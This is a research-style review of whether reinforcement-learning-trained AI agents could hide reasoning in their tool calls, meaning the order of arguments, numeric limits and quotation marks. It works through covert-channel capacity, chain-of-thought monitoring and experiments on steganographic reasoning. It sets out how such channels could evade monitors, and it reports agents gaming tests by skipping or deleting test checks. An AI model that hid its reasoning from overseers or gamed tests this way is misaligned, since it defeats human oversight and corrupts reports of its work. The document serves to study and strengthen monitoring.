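# Hidden reasoning in the tool calls of AI agents trained by reinforcement learning

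## How an agent's tool calls can hold reasoning

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to run a program, search a folder, edit a file or use a service. The software carries out the request, and the model continues from the result. The content the model puts in the call, such as a search string, a file path or a block of code, makes up the call's arguments. The model can usually still read the text of its calls at later steps, so it could store intermediate results of its reasoning in their wording, order or formatting. A person reviewing the calls might see only ordinary searches and edits.

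*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, nobody had observed a production model reasoning step by step inside text that appears to be about something else. The possibility remains open because developers train agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards a finished task and leaves the model much latitude over the text it writes along the way.

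### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model that runs the tool calls and decides what stays in the model's context, the text that the model reads at each step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This harness sends the material for a prompt (standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request) to the service that runs the model. The service converts the prompt into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model works with. The model then produces new tokens that form either a final answer or a tool call.

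In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model writes some reasoning, then a call to a tool named "shell" with two named arguments, the command to run and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command and appends the reasoning, the call and the output to the prompt. It then queries the model again, so each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls before then. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same loop to robots, with navigation and manipulation as tools.

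The reasoning in Bolin's example is a chain of thought (CoT), the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Only some agents write new reasoning before each tool call. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives the example of a question about sales revenue that requires a calculator and then a database. With "interleaved thinking" on, the model reasons about the calculator's result before it writes the database query. With it off, the query is the only text the model writes at that step.

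Because contexts are limited in size, harnesses also delete parts of them, and tool calls tend to be kept longer than the reasoning behind them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, sets out a rule that keeps the reasoning while only tool results arrive and deletes it when the user sends a new message, but keeps the history of calls and results. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* says that older Claude models drop the reasoning from earlier turns, whereas recent ones keep it by default. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional feature that deletes old tool results once the prompt passes a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default, and keeps the model's own calls unless the developer chooses to delete those too. A separate setting deletes old reasoning. With both switched on, an early step can be reduced to its tool call, with no reasoning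 before it and a placeholder where the result was. The deletion also invalidates the stored computation from that point on, so the model has to reprocess the remaining text and has only that text to work from.

Some harnesses preserve the calls less carefully. Bolin explains that Codex replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a much shorter list of items, and there is no reason to expect that list to keep the exact form of an early call.

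Later steps use what earlier steps have put outside the reasoning. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) examined what happens when a harness deletes an agent's past reasoning. The rate of risk to later behaviour was 67.3 per cent when facts the agent had worked out existed only in the reasoning, and 36.2 per cent when the agent had already written them elsewhere. The gap was smaller, at 19.8 percentage points, in comparisons within the same task, so part of the raw difference comes from the tasks themselves. Deleting all the reasoning cut the agents' score on a rule-based measure from 0.872 to 0.675. Once the relevant code was on disk, clearing the reasoning that followed left the score unchanged at 0.759. Anyone could read all of this material, so the study is relevant to where agents keep their working memory but not to whether they conceal reasoning.

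### Reinforcement learning and the reading of reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes a group of attempts at one task, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training then makes the text of the better attempts more probable and that of the worse ones less probable. In the version that DeepSeek used for *DeepSeek-V3.2*, each attempt receives an "advantage", which measures its score against the rest of its group, and the training formula applies that advantage to every token of the attempt. The formula also limits how much a change in any one token's probability can count, and it penalizes drift away from a reference model. The training set included 24,667 coding tasks drawn from real software issues, with tests that show whether the issue is fixed. A reward that depends only on whether the task was finished correctly is called an outcome reward. It does not distinguish a token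 in the chain of thought from a token in a tool call, or the file path that solved the problem from the order in which the model happened to list the arguments. Accidental quirks should average out over many attempts, since they appear in failures about as often as in successes, but a quirk that helped the model succeed would not.

The chain of thought is worth reading because this kind of training rewards results regardless of method. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that the reasoning is treated much like the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. It isn't graded directly and changes only insofar as it contributes to a rewarded result. It may therefore contain things that training punishes in the model's answers, such as an intention to cheat. They propose using a monitor, an automated system that reads the reasoning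 along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious, so that developers can block an action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

There are two reasons to think that monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. The first is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which helps a monitor for as long as the habit lasts. The second, stronger reason is that some reasoning has to be written down. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each token passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. The model can send a result from the top layer back to the bottom for further work only by writing it as a token and reading that token back in. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through written text, which serves as the model's working memory. Because models learn from human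 writing first, they mostly use this memory the way people use language, so people can follow it.

The argument from necessity also applies to tool calls, because their tokens re-enter the network in the same way as tokens in the chain of thought. If a hard task forces a model to write down its intermediate results, the model can write them in a tool call.

The practical case for reading an agent's reasoning comes from experience in training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes how GPT-4o read the output of a more advanced reasoning model that was learning to repair code. The agent often stated openly that it intended to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack". In one case it reasoned that it could define a function that skips every test, and then wrote a tool call that did so. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught far more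 cheating than one that saw only the actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found the same advantage in a broader set of tests, and found most leading reasoning models fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. Such monitoring is now routine at OpenAI. IT Brief Australia, a trade publication, reported on a March 2026 statement by the company about a monitor for its internal coding agents, which reads chains of thought, tool calls and tool outputs and misses less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic. Outside customers can see less. Anthropic gives users of its models at most a summary of the reasoning, so a company that wants to check its own agents can read the tool calls in full but not the raw reasoning.

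Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do short pieces of harmful reasoning in its activations, where no text records them, and that some dangerous acts may need hardly any reasoning. They also call the opportunity to monitor chains of thought fragile, because changes in training or model design could remove it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes much the same view in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) and recommends investment in understanding how monitorable the reasoning is. If reasoning moved out of the chain of thought and into tool calls, most monitors would still have access to the text, but they would have to recognise it as reasoning from the kind of evidence on which monitors have so far done worst.

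### A running example

A coding agent looking for a bug in a large project might make 200 calls to a file-search tool. Each call has four named arguments: the text to look for, the folder to search, the file type, and a limit on the number of results. The harness accepts the arguments in any order. The limit can be any whole number from 10 to 50, and any of these returns enough results for the agent to do its work. The model can put the search text in single or double quotation marks.

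The order of the arguments, the limit and the quotation mark are free choices, which means the agent can vary them without harming the result. It must get the search text and the folder right, or it will find nothing. Real transcripts contain many more free choices, and Schulz and colleagues single out the variable names in an agent's code.

### What counts as hidden reasoning

Several behaviours have similar names, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. The definitions here follow Schulz and colleagues.

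Steganographic messaging means hiding an already known value inside innocuous text. Suppose the agent works out in its chain of thought which part of the project contains the fault, then sets a tool call's result limit to a number that stands for that part, so that a later step can recover it. The call carries a conclusion that the agent had already reached in its chain of thought.

Encoded reasoning is step-by-step reasoning in a form people cannot read, with no attempt to make it look innocuous. For example, an agent might fill its search text with strings of seemingly meaningless symbols, working out each string from the one before. A monitor could not follow the reasoning but would almost certainly notice something odd.

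Steganographic reasoning combines the two: the model reasons step by step inside text that appears to be about something else. In the example, the agent would read a running value from the free choices in its last call, do the next step of the calculation, and put the new value into the free choices of the next call, while running searches that made sense for the task. This behaviour would do the most damage to monitoring, but Schulz and colleagues found that it was much harder for models to learn than either of its components.

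The terms have changed over time, and older results need to be read with that in mind. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) used "encoded reasoning" to mean what is called steganographic reasoning above, where a model hides the intermediate steps by steganography.

In an unfaithful chain of thought, the displayed reasoning does not correspond to the process that produced the answer. The model outputs an acceptable-sounding reason for a choice that had other causes. This differs from encoded reasoning because the text contains no encoded message to decipher. The real work took place in the activations.

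Plainly readable notes in a tool call do not count as hidden reasoning either. OpenAI gives an example from an experiment in which it penalised the agent for suspicious reasoning. The agent's chain of thought reads like an honest search for a bug, but its next tool call deletes a check from a test, and the agent writes in a code comment that it is adjusting the expectation. Anyone who opened the patch could see this. The monitor missed it because, for the experiment, OpenAI let it read only the chain of thought. Letting the monitor read the tool calls too would fix this.

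### A channel with the same model at both ends

Security researchers call such a path a covert channel, meaning one that carries information although it was not meant to or not allowed to. Butler Lampson introduced the term in 1973 in work on the confinement problem, which is the problem of keeping a program from leaking the data it handles.

In the classical case, two separate parties, such as a program with access to secrets and an accomplice outside, must agree on a code beforehand. An agent's tool calls need no such agreement because the sender and the receiver are the same model at different steps, running on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Whatever association leads the model to write a limit of 37 in a certain situation is also available when it reads the 37 later. Without such an association, the number would mean nothing to the model at either step. But reinforcement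 learning adjusts writing and reading together, through one set of weights and one reward for the whole attempt, so a code can develop without anyone intending it.

The usual remedy of cutting the connection is awkward here too, because an agent needs the record of its past calls to work.

For reinforcement learning to bring an agent to reason in this way, the channel must first have enough capacity, which is the greatest number of bits it can reliably carry per use. If the free choices in a call cannot hold a useful intermediate result, there is little to worry about. The model must also be able to compute through the channel, which means reading back what it wrote and continuing the calculation while still producing a sensible search. Training would then have to encourage this, and it is not obvious why it would when the model can write in its chain of thought without being penalised. Finally,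 it matters how much of the channel survives once developers monitor the calls, rewrite them into a standard form, or control which parts of them reach the next step.

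## How many bits a tool call can carry

The coding agent in the running example can order the four arguments of a search call in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), choose from 41 limits and use either of two kinds of quotation mark, so it can write one search in 24 × 41 × 2 = 1,968 ways. If each version stood for a different value, a later step could tell 1,968 values apart.

Each bit doubles the number of possibilities that can be distinguished, so a choice among N versions can carry log₂ N bits. The order of the arguments carries up to log₂ 24 = 4.58 bits, the limit log₂ 41 = 5.36 bits, and the quotation mark 1 bit. The total is about 10.9 bits per call, or 2,190 bits over the agent's 200 calls, roughly the size of a 270-character note. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) calculates the capacity of an agent's web browsing in the same way, with log₂ k bits for a choice among k options and log₂(k!)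 bits for the order in which the agent visits k pages.

Ten bits would be enough to identify one file among a thousand, a useful intermediate result for an agent looking for a bug.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

This count treats the 1,968 versions as equally likely. Real agents have habits, and a habit makes a choice more predictable and so less informative. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice X is, given the probability p(x) of each option:

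H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

The term log₂(1/p(x)) is large for rare options and small for common ones, and the entropy is its average. A quotation mark that is equally likely to be single or double has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent uses double marks 95 per cent of the time, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. Claude Shannon founded this theory in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. One of its examples is the telegraph, which turns letters into dots, dashes and spaces.

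Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

It is zero exactly when the two are independent. A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information between what goes in and what comes out, over all the ways the sender could divide its use among the available symbols:

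C = max I(X; Y), over all choices of p(x)

When a harness keeps the text of a call exactly, a later step reads what the earlier step wrote. This leaves no uncertainty about the call, so the mutual information equals the call's entropy. That entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when the agent uses all N versions equally often. The capacity of the search call's free choices is therefore 10.9 bits, provided that the harness doesn't change them.

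In hidden reasoning, the value that the agent hides is usually an intermediate result that the task already determines. A reader with unlimited time could work it out from the visible context and would learn nothing new from the call. The formulas are still useful because neither the monitor nor the agent at the later step has computed the result, so it is unknown to both.

### An agent that keeps its habits and one that doesn't

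Let M be the hidden value, A the argument that the agent writes and V the visible context. The call then carries this much information about M to a reader who can see the context:

I(M; A | V) = H(A | V) − H(A | M, V) ≤ H(A | V)

The inequality holds because the subtracted entropy cannot be negative. If the agent has to keep its usual distribution of calls, writing each version as often as it normally would in the same context, that distribution fixes H(A | V), and no encoding can carry more than H(A | V) bits on average. An agent that may change its distribution can use all N acceptable calls equally often and so carry log₂ N bits.

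An outcome reward does not discourage the departure, but a penalty for drifting from a reference model, like the one in DeepSeek's training formula, discourages it somewhat.

A departure from the agent's usual habits also leaves evidence. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) measures it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence per sample that a text came from the altered distribution rather than the usual one. Suppose an agent normally uses one order of arguments 90 per cent of the time and spreads the other 10 per cent evenly over the remaining 23. If it begins to use all 24 orders equally, the divergence is 2.9 bits a call. For a monitor with an accurate record of the agent's habits, the odds that something had changed would typically grow almost eightfold with every call. The full 10.9 bits are therefore available only while nobody compares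 the agent's calls with its earlier ones.

The table shows how many bits the running example can carry if the agent has certain habits, which are invented but plausible. The agent orders the arguments as just described. It sets the limit to 20 in 70 per cent of calls, to 10 in 10 per cent and to 50 in another 10 per cent, and spreads the remaining 10 per cent evenly over the other 38 numbers. It uses double quotation marks 95 per cent of the time.

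| Free choice | Versions | Bits if used evenly | Bits under these habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arguments | 24 | 4.58 | 0.92 |
| Limit on results | 41 | 5.36 | 1.88 |
| Quotation mark | 2 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Whole call | 1,968 | 10.94 | 3.09 |
| 200 calls | | about 2,190 | about 620 |

The visible context can reduce these figures much further. An agent that has written one search tends to write the next in the same form. If it repeats the previous order of arguments 99 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the other 23, the order has a conditional entropy of 0.13 bits. Over 200 calls that is about 25 bits, compared with 917 if the agent used all the orders evenly. A call that carries three bits can name one of eight modules, but an agent this regular would need many calls to convey the same information.

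### How much ordinary text can hold

Researchers in linguistic steganography, the study of hiding messages in text, have measured how close a code can come to the entropy limit. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) defines an "information utilization rate" as the length of the hidden message divided by the information content of the text. The information content is the sum of log₂(1/p) over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token it wrote.

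Pang and Bai tested three models of about seven billion parameters on general instructions. Mistral's ordinary output had an entropy of 0.82 bits per token and Qwen2's had 1.56, because these models often give one token nearly all the probability. Pang and Bai's method hid 0.79 bits per token in Mistral's text, a utilisation of 0.98. Seven earlier methods had utilisations between 0.40 and 0.87 on the same model. A detector trained on examples of text with and without hidden messages scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

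A program built for the purpose can therefore come close to the entropy limit. It replaces the model's normal random sampling and shares a secret key with the receiver, and both the program and the receiver can see the model's exact probabilities. An agent has no such control over its own sampling. It would have to steer its choices through the probabilities that its weights produce, and these results don't show that it could do so as efficiently.

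The older experiment by Ziegler and colleagues shows that how much text can hide depends heavily on what it is compared with. Their code is reversible, so the average number of hidden bits equals the entropy of the text it produces. Using GPT-2, a small early language model, they matched the model's own distribution almost perfectly, with a divergence of 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At the normal temperature, a setting that controls how random sampling is, the text held around 4 bits per word. Human judges could not tell the output from human writing at about 1 bit per word, but they began to notice at higher rates because GPT-2's own writing did not pass for human. An AI agent's calls should be compared with its own past calls, which a developer can log, rather than with what a person would have typed.

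Prose can carry many more bits than the settings of a search tool. According to *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Llama2-7B-Chat's answers to general instructions had an average entropy of 783 bits and an average length of 1,274 bytes, or about 0.6 bits per character. At that rate, a 200-character code comment would have around 120 bits of entropy, more than ten times the capacity of the search call's free choices. Some of that entropy is in what the comment says rather than how it is worded, though, and using that part to carry a message might make the comment worse. The rate also comes from an older chat model, and an agent that writes formulaic comments would have less entropy to use.

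### Estimating capacity from decoded messages

Counting the bits a tool call can carry requires a list of everything the agent was free to vary. Without such a list, an experimenter can test a particular code by hiding random n-bit messages, decoding them, and recording the fraction f that are recovered in full. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* used this method to test how well paraphrasing removes hidden messages, and later work has reused its formula.

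The formula comes from a simple model of the channel. All 2ⁿ messages are equally likely at the start, so H(M) = n. The decoder's guess, M̂, is right with frequency f. When it is wrong, the true message is equally likely to be any of the other 2ⁿ − 1. Someone who sees only the guess should therefore give probability f to the message it names and (1 − f)/(2ⁿ − 1) to each of the others. Putting these probabilities into the definition of entropy gives

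H(M | M̂) = f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

where the second term adds up the 2ⁿ − 1 equal contributions from the wrong messages. Subtracting this remaining uncertainty from the original n bits gives the capacity:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

With perfect decoding, f = 1 and C = n. With random guessing, f = 1/2ⁿ and C = 0. For an eight-bit message that arrives intact half the time, C = 8 − 0.5 × log₂ 2 − 0.5 × log₂ 510 = 8 − 0.5 − 4.5 = 3.0 bits. This is one bit less than half of the 8 bits sent, because the receiver cannot tell which messages arrived intact. That loss never exceeds about one bit, so for long messages C comes close to f × n.

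The estimate is too low whenever a wrong guess is partly right. Suppose seven of the eight bits always arrive and the eighth is random. The whole message is then correct half the time, so f is again 0.5 and the formula again gives 3.0 bits, although the channel carries 7. Fano's inequality, a standard result, shows that the estimate is never too high for a given f when all messages are equally likely.

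Roger and Greenblatt tried two alternatives in an appendix to the same paper. One treats each bit as a separate channel with its own error rate. It would give the correct 7 bits in the example above, but about 1.5 bits instead of the true 3.0 for a channel that delivers each message either intact or scrambled. The other counts the changed bits in each message. It produced the highest estimates, mostly because it fitted noise, and it gave 0.1 bits of capacity for 256 random 30-bit messages. Their overall results changed little with the choice of method.

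### Information that isn't there

Noise can look like information in any estimate of this kind, especially when an investigator has only transcripts and does not know the encoding. The natural approach is to tabulate a free choice against something the agent might be hiding, such as which of eight modules it suspects, and compute the mutual information from the observed frequencies. Even if the two are unrelated, chance will make some combinations more common than others. This unevenness raises the estimate, and because the estimate can never be negative, the errors from different tables do not cancel out.

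According to Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, the uncorrected estimate of mutual information is too high by about (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n) nats on average, for variables with r and s possible values and n samples. For two independent variables with eight values each and 200 samples, the error is 7 × 7/400 = 0.1225 nats, or about 0.18 bits, when the true value is zero. Multiplied by 200 calls, that would look like about 35 hidden bits. In Bâ's simulations with independent variables, the average uncorrected estimate was close to this formula, and subtracting the formula brought the average close to zero.

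The correction removes the average error but not the scatter of individual results. For independent variables, the uncorrected estimate multiplied by 2n roughly follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. In the example with eight values each, the estimate for an agent that hides nothing would therefore exceed 0.24 bits about one time in twenty. Someone who tested dozens of free choices this way would expect a few false alarms.

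The correction fails when there are too many possible values. Suppose the investigator tabulates all 1,968 versions of the search call against the eight modules. With 200 calls, most of the versions that appear will appear only once, and each of those will seem to determine the module perfectly. The estimate would be near 2.9 of a possible 3 bits even if the agent was hiding nothing, and the correction formula would subtract about 50 bits. It is safer to test one free choice at a time and compare the estimate with one from the same data after randomly shuffling the modules among the calls.

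A related mistake is to estimate capacity from a decoder's accuracy alone. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, notes that a decoder guessing at random will rarely score exactly 50 per cent on a finite sample. The usual formula for a one-bit channel, one minus the entropy of the accuracy, gives a small positive capacity whether the score is 48 or 52 per cent. Metere instead measures the mutual information between the bits sent and the bits recovered, applies the same correction as Bâ, expressed in bits, and sets negative results to zero.

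*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a more general limit on what samples can establish. It applies to any method that gives a lower bound on mutual information and is right at least 99 per cent of the time for every possible distribution. With N samples (at least 50), such a method will almost always report no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats. For 1,000 complete transcripts that is about 27 bits per transcript, however much the agent is hiding, so the method could not certify 2,190 hidden bits in a 200-call transcript. An investigator would need further assumptions, for instance that the agent uses the same code in every call, and the conclusion would depend on those assumptions being correct.

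### What a measured rate proves

If an experimenter hides messages with a known code and recovers them, the channel can carry at least that much, but a different code might carry far more. In *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a 67-token response about debugging holds 67 bits when the code uses the ranking of likely next tokens and 2 bits when it uses a choice between synonyms. The decoder recovered every message exactly in both cases. Testing only the synonym code would have given a correct lower bound of 2 bits, far below what the text could hold.

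The same caution applies to a measurement of zero. Metere tested 15 encoders against a system of defences. Recovering no bits from an encoder shows that the defences stop that encoder, but a different one might still get through.

A known code is also weak evidence of what a model would do unaided, a limitation that Roger and Greenblatt discuss for their own method. Programs written by people can run long calculations, share secret settings and draw on hundreds of hours of experiment, so they may hide more than any current model could. But an advanced model after long training might exploit regularities of language that no programmer has thought of. A rate achieved by an external program is therefore a lower bound on the channel's capacity and not on how much a model can hide.

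An upper bound has to come from counting the agent's free choices, and it is valid only if the count includes all of them. The figure of 10.9 bits for the search call covers three. If the agent could do ten searches in any order, the order would carry up to log₂(10!) = 21.8 more bits, or about 2.2 per call. If four different search strings would find the same code equally well, the wording would add another 2 bits. A bound that leaves nothing out is easy to state but very loose. A call of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 cannot carry more than 50 × log₂ 100,000, or about 830 bits, and nearly all of those sequences would be gibberish that no tool accepts. The useful upper bound lies between the 10.9-bit count and this one, and finding it requires knowing the tool well enough to say which calls are equivalent.

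### A bound from Kolmogorov complexity

If hidden messages always made a text more complex, an investigator could look for the extra complexity without knowing the code. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, claims to prove that they do. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A repetitive text has a short program, while a random one has no program much shorter than the text itself. Shportko considers a cover text M₁, a hidden payload P and a rewritten text M₂ that keeps the meaning of M₁ while carrying P, and concludes that

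K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n)

where n is the combined length of the two texts and O(log n) is an allowance that grows with the logarithm of n. The rewritten text would have to be more complex than the original by nearly the full complexity of the payload.

The assumptions do not support such a general conclusion. Shportko defines two texts as having the same meaning if there is a description S from which a short program can produce either one. Any two texts, even a shopping list and a legal contract, meet this definition, because S can be the two texts side by side.

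The proof then assumes that S can be recovered from M₂ because M₂ can be produced from S, which reverses the direction of the definition. A short program can produce a summary from a book, but not the book from the summary. If the step were valid, S could also be recovered from M₁, the original text. Since S gives M₂ and M₂ gives the payload, M₁ would already contain the payload. But the proof elsewhere assumes that M₁ gives no information about the payload, which would then be possible only if the payload were trivially short.

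The theorem does hold under the added condition that the original text can be recovered from the rewritten one. A text from which a reader can recover both the original and an independent payload must contain the information in both. But this does little more than restate the condition, and a rewriter normally has no reason to preserve the exact original wording.

An agent that writes its own tool calls doesn't meet the condition, since there is no original call to preserve. If its habits give each search call 3.1 bits of random variation, it could replace that variation with 3.1 bits of hidden message, and the calls would be about as complex as before. Pang and Bai's method does this for ordinary text, leaving no statistical trace that a practical test could find. Hidden reasoning also conflicts with the assumption that the payload is independent of the visible text, because an intermediate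 result follows from the task. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long a program runs, so even a result that took a lot of computation may add almost nothing to the complexity of a transcript that already contains the problem.

Complexity cannot be computed exactly, so Shportko tests the prediction with the Binoculars score, which is used to detect machine-written text and compares the probabilities that two related language models assign to a passage. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each sentence in 300 passages to hide three bits in its imagery, and a decoder recovered the bits correctly from 95.7 per cent of the sentences. These passages scored 1.65 on average, and 1.34 after another model paraphrased them, a difference far too large to be chance.

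Shportko also reports capacities of about 39 bits per kilobyte before paraphrasing and 14 after. These come from the perfect-or-scrambled formula, but with n measured in bits per kilobyte and f per sentence, which the derivation doesn't allow. With both measured per sentence, n = 3 and the formula gives about 2.6 bits per sentence before and 0.7 after. So the paraphrased passages still carried part of the message. The paraphraser may also have lowered the score just by making the prose more conventional. A test of the theorem would have to compare the encoded passages with the originals, which the experiment didn't do.

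## Whether a model can compute through the channel

Room for a few bits in each call allows hidden reasoning only if the model can also calculate with the values it stores there.

Suppose the coding agent in the running example uses the result limit to track which of eight modules it suspects. The limit in its last call stood for module 5, and the results show that module 5 gets its faulty data from module 2. When the model reaches the limit in its next call, it has to find the earlier limit in its context, recover "module 5" from it, combine that with the new results to identify module 2, and pick the number that stands for module 2. If it had already named module 2 in its chain of thought, it would only have to pick the number.

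### Why long calculations have to be written down

A longer context gives each layer of a transformer more to process but adds no layers. Complexity theorists study this limit on depth in circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal. They showed that a TC0 circuit can reproduce any single pass through a transformer if the numbers inside the model have modest precision. TC0 is a class of circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is, and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Each gate can take any number of inputs. Some are majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1, and these let the circuit count.

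Some tasks that look sequential need only counting. For example, if a light switch starts in the off position and each of 24 instructions is either to flip it or to leave it alone, the final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd. A circuit can therefore process all 24 instructions at once.

In a harder task, a shell game, a ball starts under one of five cups in a row. Each instruction either moves every cup one place along, with the last going to the front, or swaps the first cup with the second and the fourth with the fifth. If the ball starts in first place, moving along and then swapping brings it back to first, but swapping and then moving along takes it to third. Because the order matters, counting the instructions of each kind isn't enough.

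A circuit can still save time by merging neighbouring instructions into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the length. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of this depth can solve using gates with two inputs. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) explains that Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking rearrangements of this kind is "NC1-complete". This means that any other state-tracking task in the class can be converted into one about rearranging five objects, according to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). If a constant-depth circuit could solve the shell game, then constant-depth circuits could solve every problem in NC1. The standard conjecture is that no such circuit exists, though nobody has proved it.

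If the conjecture is right, any given transformer must fail at the shell game beyond some number of moves unless it writes down the ball's position along the way. If it does, it only has to work out one move at a time from the last written position. Evaluating code and following a chess game from a list of moves can have the same structure, according to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, so the limit applies to the kind of work coding agents do.

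The theory doesn't give the length at which a real model fails. Ten rounds of merging would cover 1,000 moves, and large models have dozens of layers, so in theory they could track long sequences without writing anything down. He and colleagues tested small transformers on sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that had learned to write the running result answered correctly at every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased that text before the answer. Models trained without it could handle only short sequences, though the length at which they failed increased with their number of layers.

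This argument doesn't require the written text to be readable. He and colleagues prove that if the text is replaced with anything that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler or a restatement of the question, accuracy falls to the best a shallow circuit can do. A private code in the arguments of tool calls would satisfy the theorem as well as plain English in a chain of thought.

### Separating the hiding from the reasoning

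Earlier experiments had produced steganographic messaging and encoded reasoning by training models against monitors, but left open whether such training would also produce a combination of the two. Schulz and colleagues set out to compare all three behaviours on equal terms. They switched off the model's chain of thought and gave it two tasks. The main task was to answer an ordinary request, and the side task was a calculation in several steps. They also gave the model a scheme for encoding the result of each step in its answer to the main task. Most of the schemes used the answer's formatting and didn't change its meaning. The model gave its final answer to the side task on a separate line at the end.

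In the messaging condition, the prompt supplied the values. In the encoded reasoning condition, the model had no main task and openly wrote its results as a string of unrelated words. Only the steganographic reasoning condition combined the calculation with the main task.

The side tasks were the light switch, a running total that keeps only the remainder after division by three, and the five-cup shell game. The experimenters also measured each model's accuracy when it could reason freely and when it had to answer immediately (the no-CoT baseline). The no-CoT baseline matters more because if a model does no better than that, the text it wrote did not help it.

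The monitor, GPT-5-mini, read each answer without its final line and scored it from 1 to 10 for content that seemed to serve a purpose other than the main task. A score of 3 or less counted as covert. In checks, ordinary answers averaged between 1.0 and 1.5, and answers with the values placed conspicuously at the front averaged between 7.0 and 9.9. The monitor did not know the encoding scheme. Schulz and colleagues point out that a monitor with a description of the formatting schemes could decode them, so a low score means only that the text looked normal to a strong reader.

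### Results in ordinary text

The experimenters first tried prompting eight leading models on ten-step sequences. Several models could accurately hide values they were given without arousing suspicion, but essentially none were both accurate and covert when they also had to calculate the values. They encoded the first few values correctly and then guessed the rest. On the shell game, no model's covert answers beat its own baseline without chain of thought, although GPT-5.5 beat its baseline with encoded reasoning. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the models worked out the first few values in their activations and then wrote them down, using the channel only to pass messages.

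Reinforcement learning widened the gap. The experimenters trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, on the light switch with five instructions. They rewarded it for every value it encoded correctly and reduced the reward as the monitor's suspicion rose. The model learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging in about 100 training steps. At step 760, its encoding accuracy on steganographic reasoning was stuck at 69 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. That figure overstates the model's ability, because it was near chance from the third of the five values on. Getting the first two values right and guessing the other three would give 70 per cent on average.

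The scheme might have suited the model badly, so in another run the model designed its own. It reached 99 per cent on messaging within 140 steps, but steganographic reasoning stayed between 54 and 59 per cent from step 100 until the last test at step 280.

A model that fails under reinforcement learning may be unable to compute through the channel, or it may never have stumbled on the behaviour that training would reward. Supervised fine-tuning rules out the second explanation by training the model directly on correctly encoded answers. The table shows how many fine-tuning steps each of six models needed to encode 95 per cent of the values correctly. For models that never reached 95 per cent, it gives the length of the run and the final accuracy. Chance accuracy is 33 per cent for the running total and 20 per cent for the shell game.

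| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 (20 times) | 700 | not by 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 (9.7 times) | 500 | 2,300 (4.6 times) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 (2.4 times) |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 (2.7 times) | 300 | 900 (3.0 times) |
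| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | not by 19,000 (50%) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 (36%) | not tested | not tested |

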